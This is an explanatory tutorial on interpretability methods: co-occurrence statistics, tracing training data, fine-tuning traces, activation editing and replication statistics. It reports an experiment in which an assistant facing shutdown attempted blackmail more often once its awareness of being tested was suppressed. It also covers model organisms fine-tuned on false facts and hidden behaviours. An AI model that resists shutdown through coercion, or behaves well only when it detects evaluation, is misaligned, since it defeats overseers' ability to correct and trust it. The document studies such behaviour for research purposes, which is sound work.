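PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] = log₂(observed count / expected count)

Here p(x) is the share of fixed-length text windows, such as 50-word stretches, that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A PMI of zero means the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence.

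Suppose the invented model trained on a billion windows, of which 500,000 contain "prison":

| Phrase | Windows with the phrase | Expected with "prison" | Observed with "prison" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never leaves" | 1,000,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 2 bits |
| "assistant" | 1,000,000 | 500 | 480 | −0.06 bits |

If the words occurred independently, the expected count would be 1,000,000 × 500,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 500. "Never leaves" appears with "prison" four times that often. It appears with "assistant" 480 times, which is effectively no association, since chance alone would move a count of 500 up or down by about √500, or 22. This matches the earlier two-by-two prompt test, where the reading depended on the phrase and not on the subject.

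Even with a PMI of two bits, only 0.2% of the windows with "never leaves" contain "prison", compared with 0.05% of all windows. The finder should therefore compute the PMI of "never leaves" with other words too. If "home" scores 4 bits and " home" was far from the top of the lens's list, co-occurrence alone is a poor explanation for " prison".

Counts for pairs can also hide an association that needs all three terms. If "assistant" and "never leaves" are independent, about 1,000 windows contain both. "Prison" appears in 0.2% of windows with "never leaves", so about 2 of those 1,000 should contain it if "assistant" adds nothing. A count of 20 would mean that text about assistants who never leave mentions prison ten times as often as expected from the phrase alone, even though "assistant" and "prison" show no association overall.

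PMI also exaggerates the association between rare words. If two words each appear in 10 windows and appear together in one, their expected joint count is 0.0000001, so that single window gives them a PMI of 23 bits. A minimum joint count, such as 50, excludes these pairs.

### What the counts leave out

Most obviously, the counts miss paraphrases such as "The inmate spent thirty years in his cell", which adds nothing to either count but could help a model learn the association. The counts also include unrelated senses of a word. Many windows containing "assistant" will be about shop assistants or assistant professors, so a PMI near zero is weak evidence about AI assistants.

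Associations can also be indirect. If "never leaves" often appears with "cell", and "cell" with "prison", a model may connect "never leaves" with prisons even if the phrase never appears in the same window of text as "prison".

Counts from pretraining text also exclude the data used in later training. Developers train a chat model on conversations and on people's preferences between answers, and the model probably learns much about its own role as an assistant from this data. A thousand conversations about captive assistants would barely change counts taken over a billion windows, but they could matter a great deal for this claim. So a low PMI doesn't rule out an ordinary association, although a high PMI makes one plausible.

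### Frequency and learned relations

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) examines how far simple counts explain the facts that models seem to know. Two of its hypotheses are that a model gives the word that appears most often with the phrasing, regardless of the subject, and that it gives the word that appears most often with the subject, regardless of the phrasing. In the invented case, "never leaves" is the phrasing and "assistant" is the subject, so the counts support only the first hypothesis.

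The direct test would be to change the co-occurrence counts, retrain the model and see whether its answers change. The paper calls this "highly impractical" for large models and estimates the effects from observational data instead. Such estimates depend on assumptions about what else varies with the counts. For instance, frequent pairs may also appear in clearer sentences.

High counts alone don't justify dismissing a reading as mere co-occurrence. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. A model represents this relation linearly if a single linear map takes each country's vector to the vector for its capital, for example from France to Paris and from Japan to Tokyo. At every stage of pretraining, the model was more likely to represent a relation linearly if its subjects and objects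 appeared together more often in the pretraining text. The model is therefore most likely to encode the relation for pairs with high counts. Only tests of the relation itself, like those in the first table, can distinguish a learned relation from mere co-occurrence.

### Searching open training data

Anyone can count words in the training data of a few model families. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. OLMo2-1B's whole training pipeline and data are public, as Szablewski and colleagues note, so a search can also include the later training stages.

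*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine for corpora of a trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of "never leaves" are next to each other. The engine finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 40 steps each for a trillion tokens. The distance between them gives the count. To count how often two strings appear near each other, a researcher can look up every occurrence of the rarer one, or a random sample of them, and check the surrounding words for the other.

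In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool on this engine that traces a model's output back to its training text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the tool starts at each word of the output and finds the longest stretch from there that occurs verbatim in the corpus. It then trims stretches that break off inside a word and drops any that lie inside a longer match. In an answer about Celine Dion, for example, it matched "Born on March 30, 1968, in".

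OLMoTrace isn't much use for a single word like " prison", which would match hundreds of thousands of passages. It's more useful for the invented prompt or the model's reply to it. If "answers every question and never leaves the building" came from a prison novel in the corpus, that novel would be a specific explanation for the reading.

An exact-match search fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it performed much worse than a rival method, because each renamed variable split the match into short pieces that appear in many files.

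### When the training data are closed

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can run these searches. There are some partial substitutes:

- **Count in a public corpus.** For everyday phrases, large collections of web text probably give similar PMI values. This works less well for specialised subjects, and it leaves out the company's own chat data.
- **Run the prompt on an open model.** If " prison" also appears in OLMo, the finder can check the counts there. An explanation that works for OLMo becomes more plausible for the closed model, though it may still be wrong.
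- **Measure the association in the model's own predictions.** The finder takes passages in which "prison" could plausibly come next and compares the probability of " prison" with "never leaves" and with "often leaves" in the text before it. A rise from 0.001 to 0.004 is 2 bits. This includes paraphrases, indirect links and later training, but it can't show which training text produced the association.

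According to *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, the strength of a model's linear representations carries information about its pretraining corpus, so researchers might eventually be able to estimate how often a country and its capital appeared together without seeing the data. This would help less with " prison", because "never leaves" and "prison" aren't the subject and object of a fact.

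### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

All these methods look for a link between the prompt and the word. A word can also appear because the model recently trained on that subject, whatever the prompt is about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, demonstrated this with 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

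- 20 had trained on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, for example about baking cakes.
- 6 had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, which also makes models misbehave more generally.
- 6 had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it.
- 1 had trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats.

The method compares each fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning:

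1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, save the activations at each of the first five tokens, and subtract: δ_j = h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(original), where j is the position.
3. Average δ_j over the passages. Differences that depend on a particular passage mostly cancel out, which leaves whatever the fine-tuning adds to every text.
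4. Turn the average into words with Patchscopes or the logit lens, or use it to steer the fine-tuned model.

At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscopes tokens were related to the fine-tuning subject. The tokens included "Culinary" for one of the cake models, and "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the cat model. The logit lens gave similar but weaker results. When Minder and colleagues steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

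The language model that judged which tokens were relevant was given the subject in advance, which makes related words easier to find. Three judges agreed only moderately, but all found far more relevant tokens in the activation differences than in ordinary activations. A blind test provides stronger evidence. Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 the tokens and some steered text, but not the subject, and let it send five prompts to the models. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. Without the tokens and steered text, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

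*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also found such traces using another method, a relative of the sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models together. In all 10 narrowly fine-tuned models it tested, it found latents that reflected the fine-tuning and confirmed them by steering.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two of them predicted ordinary text better, as overfitting would imply. The result for the third was unclear, because its activations had changed so much that replacing almost any direction did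 damage.

### What reduces the traces

The main remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues added varying amounts of web text to 40,000 documents of false facts. Even 4,000 unrelated texts reduced the traces substantially. With 40,000, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the fine-tuning subject. With 80,000, steered text was roughly as close to that subject as unsteered text, though one model's token lists still contained some relevant words.

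Mixing also made the models absorb the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Using fewer fine-tuning documents involved the same trade-off. Removing the direction of the trace from the activations during fine-tuning helped only a little. For most of the models, fine-tuning trained only small added matrices. Updating all of a model's weights instead left slightly stronger traces.

Some of the benefit of mixing may therefore come from weaker learning. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by matching how often their models showed the trained behaviour. They mixed in equal amounts of unrelated data and had activation oracles identify the behaviour. In eight comparisons, mixing clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Logit-lens readings tended to be weaker after mixing, but many were too close to the noise to compare.

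Fine-tuning a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the behaviour produced a larger effect. Oracle accuracy averaged 16.3% for models trained this way and 41.1% for directly trained models, even though both kinds showed the behaviour equally often. This is possibly because the answers look like ordinary conversation, so the fresh model has less unusual text to overfit to.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against mixing in chat data arbitrarily, because some of the models trained this way wrote worse answers and less natural reasoning. They recommend training on preferences between answers and then moving the weights part of the way back to the original:

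W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_fine-tuned

where q is between 0 and 1. They also found that the logit lens revealed the trained behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general abilities. Across 19 models, the correlation with scores on a general knowledge test was 0.76. When a lens shows nothing in a fine-tuned model, the cause may therefore be damage from the fine-tuning.

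Broad fine-tuning seems to leave much weaker traces. Minder and colleagues found little or nothing readable after ordinary chat training, and only faint traces in three models adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images. A specialised model is therefore more likely to have this problem than a general chat model.

### Recent training as an explanation for " prison"

Suppose the developer of the invented model last fine-tuned it on prison memoirs. " prison" might then appear at layer 23 whether the prompt is about assistants, gardening or train timetables. A second lens would show the same token, other researchers would replicate the result, and steering along the token's direction would produce text about prisons. The reading would be real, but it would reflect the subject of the fine-tuning data rather than the model's response to this prompt.

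The test is to read layer 23 at the first few tokens of several thousand unrelated passages. If the finder has the model from before the fine-tuning, they should subtract its activations. A strong trace may still be visible without this subtraction. When Minder and colleagues updated all the weights of Gemma3 1B, they could read the subject directly from the fine-tuned model's activations. Weaker traces won't show up without the subtraction, so finding nothing is weak evidence that there is no trace.

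A readout from a fine-tuned model needs the same readout from the original model as a control, where the original is available. Gemma3 1B's readouts at the first token contained coding words even before fine-tuning, so they looked relevant to a model fine-tuned on false facts about code comments.

The average-score correction described earlier also removes most of a constant trace, but only if the average is taken from the fine-tuned model rather than the model before fine-tuning.

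Searching the fine-tuning data for the word isn't a reliable shortcut. The data that gave one model its preference for cats consisted only of numbers, so a search for "cat" would have found nothing.

The hardest case is a model fine-tuned on the claim itself, for instance on documents which state that assistants are captives. Such a model would be expected to show a trace about captivity whether or not it had accepted the claim. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into training data containing harmful advice, the traces became weaker, but the models gave misaligned answers as often as before or only slightly less often. To find out whether a model had accepted a false fact, they used separate tests in which it chose between a true and a false statement, answered open questions on the subject, and judged which of two conflicting accounts was more likely to be true. The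 finder would need similar tests about assistants, because a trace of the training subject can't show what the model concluded from it.

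## Testing whether the model uses what was read

The token " prison" could appear in this cell because it was left over from recent training, because it was carried over from the prompt, or because the model has a settled view of assistants. In each case, removing " prison" would affect the model's behavior differently. To test this, a researcher changes the activation partway through a run and lets the remaining layers run on the changed version.

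### Three ways to change an activation

Each intervention needs a direction v that stands for " prison". For a logit lens, v is the word's row in the unembedding. For a J-lens, it is that row multiplied by the lens's matrix J_ℓ.

**Removal**, often called ablation, deletes the part of the activation that lies along v. With v scaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (v · h) v

If the model represents the assistant as a captive and uses that representation, removing it should make the model's answers about assistants more like its answers about people who are free to leave.

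**Swapping** puts a second concept in the place of the first. The method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sets the directions for the two words side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t]. It computes c = V⁺h, the two amounts that together come closest to rebuilding h, and then exchanges them:

h′ = h + α V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which avoids counting any overlap between the two directions twice. σ reverses the two entries of c, and α is 1 unless the researcher wants a stronger change. The edit changes nothing perpendicular to the two directions. If the finder swaps " prison" for " hotel", the model should answer questions about the assistant as if the assistant were a guest. This test is more demanding than removal, because damaging a model can easily make an answer worse but will rarely produce the specific answer that the finder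 wrote down beforehand.

**Steering** adds a fixed amount of the direction, whatever the activation already contains:

h′ = h + αv

Steering with a positive α should bring out captivity in neutral prompts about assistants, and a negative α should suppress it in the original prompt. But α can be far larger than any amount the model produces on its own. Steering therefore shows what the later layers can do with a direction, which may not be what they did with it on this prompt.

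### Controls for size, word and damage

Any edit to an activation may change the output, so the researcher has to compare removing the " prison" direction with subtracting random vectors of the same length. Suppose an activation has 4,000 numbers and a length of 100, and its cosine with " prison" is 0.16. Removing " prison" subtracts a vector of length 16, so the random vectors should also have length 16. Removing a random direction is too small an edit for this comparison. Its cosine with the activation is typically about 1/√4,000, so removing it subtracts a vector of length only about 1.6 and will nearly always look harmless.

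Even random directions of the same length are too weak a control. Anthropic researchers measured how strongly each feed-forward network amplifies different directions of equal length. In Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, amplification of J-lens directions rose to roughly ten times that of random ones. An edit along the direction for " silver" could therefore disturb the output where a random edit of the same size wouldn't. Directions for control words, scaled to the same length, are a better comparison. Some of these words should come from the same category as " prison", such as " hospital" and " school".

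The finder also needs to measure general damage, usually by making the same edit on unrelated text and recording how often the model's top next token changes. Testing the edited model on different tasks can also reveal damage. When the Anthropic researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and find answers in a passage, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero in the strongest version of the edit. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. General damage is unlikely to explain that difference, since writing out the steps gives a damaged model more chances to go wrong.

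### Swapping a step that the answer doesn't name

The best evidence that models use what a J-lens shows comes from questions with an unstated step. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" at every position, the answer became "6". Neither animal appears in the question or either answer, so the swap can't have worked by making the model say "ant".

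The same thing happened with a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight", and the model's next line ended with "the coming fight". Swapping the "fight" direction for the "light" direction made the line end with "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme to "morning", which neither direction represents.

The Anthropic researchers repeated the test on 50 factual questions like the spider one, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer fitted the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

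A swap could also succeed if the direction for "spider" happened to contain some of the direction for "8". The researchers tested this by swapping the answers directly. If the "spider" swap worked only because of this overlap, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier. Overlap may still explain other cases, since an outside group found some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, where the two swaps were about equally effective.

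If "France" is a general-purpose representation, one swap should also change the answers to many different questions. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and the answers changed to match. They then tried 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of them, and in 101 when the swap strength α was set to 2. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and number-word swaps never succeeded.

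Most of the failures occurred where the lens showed the original concept only weakly before the swap. For number words, a failed swap could mean either that the model does its arithmetic outside the directions the lens can find or that it represents a small number along a direction that doesn't match the token.

Whether the model uses a reading can also depend on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question that followed. The model then said that the passage was in French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, and gave the franc as the old currency. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. Over eight passages, the lens showed the language about equally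 often in all of these tasks.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take this as a sign that the swapped content matters only for non-routine behaviour. The result of checking a single word can therefore depend on which behaviour is tested. Anyone who had tested only the continuation would have concluded that the model ignores "Spanish".

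### When the edit works through the text

In a commentary that appears alongside that of Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cautions that steering may only make a word more or less likely to be said. In a long reply, everything the model writes afterwards depends on whether that word is in the text, so this small effect can greatly change the final behaviour.

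Nanda's example is a test in which an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. The Anthropic researchers removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from Sonnet 4.5. The share of replies whose reasoning stated that the situation was a test then fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180. They conclude that the model had behaved better partly because it knew it was being tested. Nanda's simpler explanation is that the edit stopped the model from writing that this was a test, and that reasoning without such a sentence is more likely to end in blackmail.

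He still expects some direct effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. The numbers modestly support this. About 52 of the 180 unedited replies didn't mention a test. At the edited model's blackmail rate of 7%, about four of those would have involved blackmail, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. But replies that don't mention a test may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't settle the question.

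A direct check would be to leave the activations alone and ban the words from the output. If blackmail rises just as much, the activations aren't needed to explain the result. Researchers can also avoid the problem by measuring the next token before the model has written anything, as in the spider question. When the Anthropic researchers removed the ten strongest directions at each position, they kept any word that was among the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would affect the model's reasoning more than its output.

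Sometimes an edit has an effect that word suppression can't explain. The same researchers wrote 63 prompts that imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked the model to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Removing "France" in the earlier middle layers made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake. If the removal had only suppressed the word, this error should have become rarer. An edit of the same size against another concept in the same category raised the error rate only slightly.

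### The subspace-patching illusion

An edit along one direction can change the output in the predicted way even though the model never uses that direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this happens in patching, where a researcher copies the amount along v from one run into another. Adapted to the invented case, their argument needs two perpendicular directions of length 1:

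- d has the value +1 on prompts about captives and −1 on other prompts, but later layers ignore it.
- m would make later layers talk about prisons, but the model's activations always have 0 along it.

Neither direction explains the model's behavior. If we patch a prompt about a free person along v = (d + m)/√2, using the value from a prompt about a captive, the value along v goes from −1/√2 to +1/√2. The patch therefore adds √2 · v, which is d + m. The activation now has 0 along d and 1 along m, and the model starts producing text about prisons. Patching along d alone or m alone would have had no effect.

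Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for directions that changed the model's answer when patched. When they removed the part of the directions they found that later computation doesn't use, most of the effect disappeared, even though removing an unused part shouldn't make a difference.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues showed that directions most people would accept as correct explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion. They argued that the examples found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The dispute is partly about what to call an illusion, and the arithmetic above holds whichever side is right.

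Later work suggests that the main danger is the search for a direction that passes the test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used very flexible, non-linear maps instead of single directions, and these passed this kind of intervention test perfectly even on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. A successful patch is therefore weaker evidence if someone searched harder for a direction that worked.

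Lens directions have an advantage here because nobody chooses them to make a particular edit work. But a J-lens direction measures how the output would respond, so it could include a component like m that the model never activates. To check this, the finder can average the layer-23 activations over real prompts about captives, do the same for real prompts about free people, and add the difference between the two averages. In the example above, the difference is 2d, and adding it correctly has no effect.

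### Chinese phrases after a line of verse

One case began with a chance observation and went through most of these steps. Nanda and two researchers he supervised, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B as part of a wider replication. They applied it to lines of verse such as "the drummer boy kept the marching column in line,". At the next line break, the lens showed Chinese phrases such as 什么意思 ("what does this mean") and 这句话 ("this sentence"), each of which is a single token in Qwen's vocabulary. The words "poem" and "song" appeared shortly afterwards.

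The line reads like ordinary prose until it breaks off, so the researchers guessed that the phrases mark a point where the model identifies what kind of text it is processing. They called four of the phrases interpretative meta-tokens. At this stage, the evidence was no better than for " prison", since they had chosen both the phrases and their explanation after seeing the outputs.

They then looked at other texts and found that the phrases also appeared in crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and short unclear sentences, and much less often in Wikipedia articles. The phrases appeared fairly often in general chat data, which might contain many ambiguous sentences, but the group hadn't examined this closely. It was also unclear whether the correct genre usually followed the phrases.

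Adding "A poem:" before the verse gave a more specific test. The phrases mostly disappeared, and words for genres replaced them. The phrases would have stayed if the lens showed them after any line break or if they were merely associated with verse.

Finally, they tested whether the model used the phrases. They wrote prompts with puns, rhymes or hints at wordplay, and steered the model with a negative α along the phrases' J-lens directions. For each prompt and direction, they used the strongest setting that kept the replies coherent. They sampled 50 replies per prompt, and another language model judged whether each coherent reply showed recognition of the context. Steering away from the phrases consistently lowered recognition, while steering away from random tokens, with the strongest setting chosen in the same way, had little or no effect.

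For example, the unedited model answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by explaining the pun on "beat", while the steered model praised the egg's nutritional value. In their first account, the researchers said they had picked the sample replies by hand to illustrate the effect, so the samples only show what the judge was looking for, and the evidence is the judged rates.

Removal, by contrast, generally had no effect. The researchers suggest that the lens directions only approximate the ones the model uses, which would explain the difference. If the model holds an amount a along its own direction, and the lens direction has a cosine of 0.5 with it, removal takes away only 0.5², or a quarter, of the content and leaves 0.75a. Negative steering can cancel all of it with a push of 2a along the lens direction, but this also adds about 1.7a of something unrelated, so it is more likely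 to damage the model.

The researchers acknowledge this risk and call the results preliminary. The phrases might indicate confusion, or be a side effect of working out the context without contributing to it. Pushing a model away from "what does this mean" might also make it less likely to explain anything, including a pun it had recognised. The controls don't rule this out, because a random token has nothing to do with language or meaning. Other phrases about explaining or translating would be a better control. The rhymes are less open to this objection, because the steered sample didn't rhyme, and a model can continue a poem in rhyme without explaining anything.

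Only a fairly narrow claim remains, which is that something close to these directions helps this model recognise certain kinds of ambiguous text. An automated search for more tokens of this kind found only a handful of plausible candidates.

### Removing " prison"

Before making the edit, the finder has to name the behaviour it should change, and that behaviour shouldn't involve the word "prison". The finder could extend the invented prompt with this text: "One day the door is open. Does the assistant stay or leave? Answer in one word." A captive would be more likely to leave, so removing " prison" should lower the probability of "leave" relative to "stay". The added text moves the last position, so the finder must first check that " prison" still appears in the new grid.

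Removing it in one cell is unlikely to be enough, because later layers can retrieve the same content from other positions. The finder can remove it at every position from layer 15 to layer 37, the middle stretch estimated earlier. Invented results might look like this:

| Edit | "Leave", assistant | "Leave", lighthouse keeper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 60% |
| Remove " prison" | 41% | 38% |
| Subtract random vectors of the same length | 61% | 60% |
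| Subtract the directions for 100 control words, same length | 55–66% | 54–65% |

If the same removal barely changes the model's predictions on unrelated text, the model uses something along the " prison" direction to answer this question. It does so equally when the prompt is about the lighthouse keeper, so the content comes from the sentence about never leaving the building. To support the finder's claim, the removal would have to change the model's answers about assistants in prompts that don't mention confinement, and change them more than its answers about other workers.

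If removal changes nothing, several explanations remain open:

- **There was nothing to remove.** The reading was an artefact of the lens.
- **The model holds the content but doesn't use it for this answer,** as with "Spanish" when the model continued the passage.
- **The direction was wrong.** Nanda's group also saw "gcd" in the lens when Qwen calculated lowest common multiples, one method for which is to multiply the numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor. The lens direction for "gcd" had no causal effect. But when they built directions from average activations and swapped a divisor of 9 for 3, the model's answer for 27 and 90 changed from 270 to 810, exactly what the method gives with the wrong divisor.
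- **Later layers restored the content.** The Anthropic researchers built directions for unspoken steps without using the lens, and split each into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. Swapping the remainder still changed 28% of answers, but only 6% when they held the related J-lens amounts at their original values in every layer. Much of its effect had come from later layers writing the concept back.

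To narrow these down, whoever found the reading can try the same edit on a case where the answer is known. If removing " spider" from layers 15 to 37 of the same model doesn't lower the probability it assigns to the animal having eight legs, the method is too weak for a null result on " prison" to be informative.

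## Replicating across prompts, refits and models, and wording the result

By this point, the researcher has read " prison" with several lenses, reworded the prompt and removed the word's direction, choosing at each step which result to follow up. A replication removes those choices because the researcher fixes the criterion beforehand and applies it once to material that wasn't used to form the claim.

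The earlier invented results leave two claims to test. The narrow claim is that this model represents confinement when a text says that someone never leaves a building. The original, broader claim is that the model represents assistants as captives. That claim should hold even for prompts that don't mention leaving, so it needs its own set of prompts.

### Fixing the test beforehand

1. **Write down the test.** A hit might be " prison" or one of five listed synonyms in the top ten, at any of layers 20 to 26, in the last position, under a J-lens fitted on a named set of texts. The finder also writes down the number of prompts, the number of hits that counts as a pass, and the grounds for dropping a prompt. Giving a dated copy to someone else prevents later adjustments.
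2. **Collect new prompts.** Someone who hasn't seen the first grid should write them, or the finder can draw them from existing text by a fixed rule.
3. **Run the test once.** Running it again under a changed rule is a new search.
4. **Report every result,** including the misses, the dropped prompts and any lens that disagreed.

The same rule has to apply to the control words. Six words at seven layers have 42 chances to reach the top ten, so the fair comparison is six control words at the same seven layers.

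### Setting the pass mark

Suppose sets of control words score a hit on 5% of prompts. If the prompts are independent and each gives a hit with probability p, the chance of at least k hits in n prompts is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ_{i=k}^{n} C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. With ten prompts and p = 0.05, three or more hits happen by chance 1.2% of the time. If the true rate is 60%, three or more happen 98.8% of the time.

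| Prompts | Hits needed | Passes by chance (rate 5%) | Passes if the true rate is 30% | Passes if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8.6% | 85.1% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.2% | 61.7% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.1% | 35.0% | 94.5% |
| 30 | 5 | 1.6% | 97.0% | over 99.9% |

Requiring at least three hits in ten prompts works well for a strong effect, but more than a third of the time it would miss an effect with a true rate of 30%. Anyone who expects a weak effect needs about 30 prompts.

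The 5% is an estimate. If it comes from 5 hits on 100 prompts, the true rate for control words could be as high as 10%, and three or more hits in ten would then happen by chance 7% of the time. Reading the control words on several hundred prompts takes little extra work and makes the estimate precise enough.

Adding prompts after a failure also weakens the test. A researcher who tries up to three batches of ten prompts and stops at the first pass has a 3.4% chance of passing by luck, compared with 1.2% for one batch.

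A result of no hits needs a calculation too. The highest rate that is still compatible with no hits in n prompts, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When no hits are found, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the hit rate is 26% for 10 prompts and 9.5% for 30. If a test of the broad claim finds no hits on ten prompts about assistants, " prison" could still appear on a quarter of all such prompts. After 30 prompts without a hit, it probably appears on fewer than one in ten.

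### Ten variants of one template

All these figures assume independent prompts. Ten versions of "The assistant answers every question and never leaves the building" that differ only in the verb aren't independent, because whatever made one version give a hit will probably affect the others. In the extreme case, all ten hit or miss together. The chance of passing by luck is then 5% whatever the pass mark, and a real effect that holds for 60% of templates passes only 60% of the time.

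Survey statisticians use a formula for this. If each template has m variants, and ρ is the correlation between variants of the same template, then n prompts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.6, ten variants of one template are worth 1.6 prompts, while three variants of each of ten templates are worth 13.6. It is therefore better to write new templates than new variants. A finder who wants variants anyway can count each template once, as a hit if most of its variants hit, and measure the control words the same way.

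### A neuron whose meaning depended on the dataset

Different templates can still share a source, which can mislead just as badly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret individual neurons, the single numbers that make up an activation, from the sentences that activated them most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what various songs meant. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

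This neuron wasn't unusual. Annotators looked at the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons and found a shared pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of sets of ten random sentences. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions in the activations produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so an interpretable pattern is weak evidence that the model uses a direction.

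Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of this to the data. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore often come from a single cluster, and that cluster differs between datasets. They also attribute part of it to differences between annotators, some of whom reported nearly three times as many patterns per direction as others.

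In any one dataset, for 23 to 30% of the pairings of a common word with a neuron, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairings showed such a trend in all four datasets, but chance alone would produce almost none.

For the narrow claim about " prison", the new prompts should therefore come from several kinds of text, such as fiction, news, forum posts and chat. The finder should report hits separately for each kind, because seven hits in ten could mean that the reading appears in all the fiction and nowhere else.

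### Refitting the lens

New prompts test whether the reading generalises within one model under one lens. The remaining replications change the lens or the model:

| What changes | What a second success makes unlikely | What could still explain both results |
|---|---|---|
| The text used to fit the lens | An accident of the fitting text | A fault in the unembedding; an echo of the prompt |
| The checkpoint | A passing state at one moment in training | The starting weights and the data |
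| The random seed | An accident of the starting weights or data order | The training data and method |
| The model's size | A quirk of one size | The training data and method |
| The model family | A quirk of one developer's design, tokeniser or training | Associations common in web text |

Refitting the lens is the easiest way to replicate a reading. Anthropic fitted its J-lens on 1,000 prompts, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the qualitative results don't depend on this number. According to Nanda, the paper's comparisons show that ten prompts work almost as well and even one gives a respectable lens. His group used 25 prompts of 128 tokens for Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several of Anthropic's experiments. They also fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on four prompts, which took about an hour on eight graphics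 processors. That lens seemed to do reasonably well, although they didn't check it thoroughly.

These results show how well a lens finds known words on average, but the rank of " prison" could still change from one fit to the next. The compute needed rises in proportion to the number of prompts, so fitting 40 lenses on 25 prompts each takes about as much as fitting one on 1,000. Five 25-prompt lenses, each fitted on separate texts, are enough to show how much the word's rank depends on the fit.

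*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on Camila Blank's Hugging Face account, has ready-made J-lenses for eight open models, which make it easy to try a reading on another model. But the lenses were all fitted on 25 prompts from the same collection of text. A word that appears under several of them could appear because of that shared text, so at least one model needs a lens fitted on different text.

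### Checkpoints and random seeds

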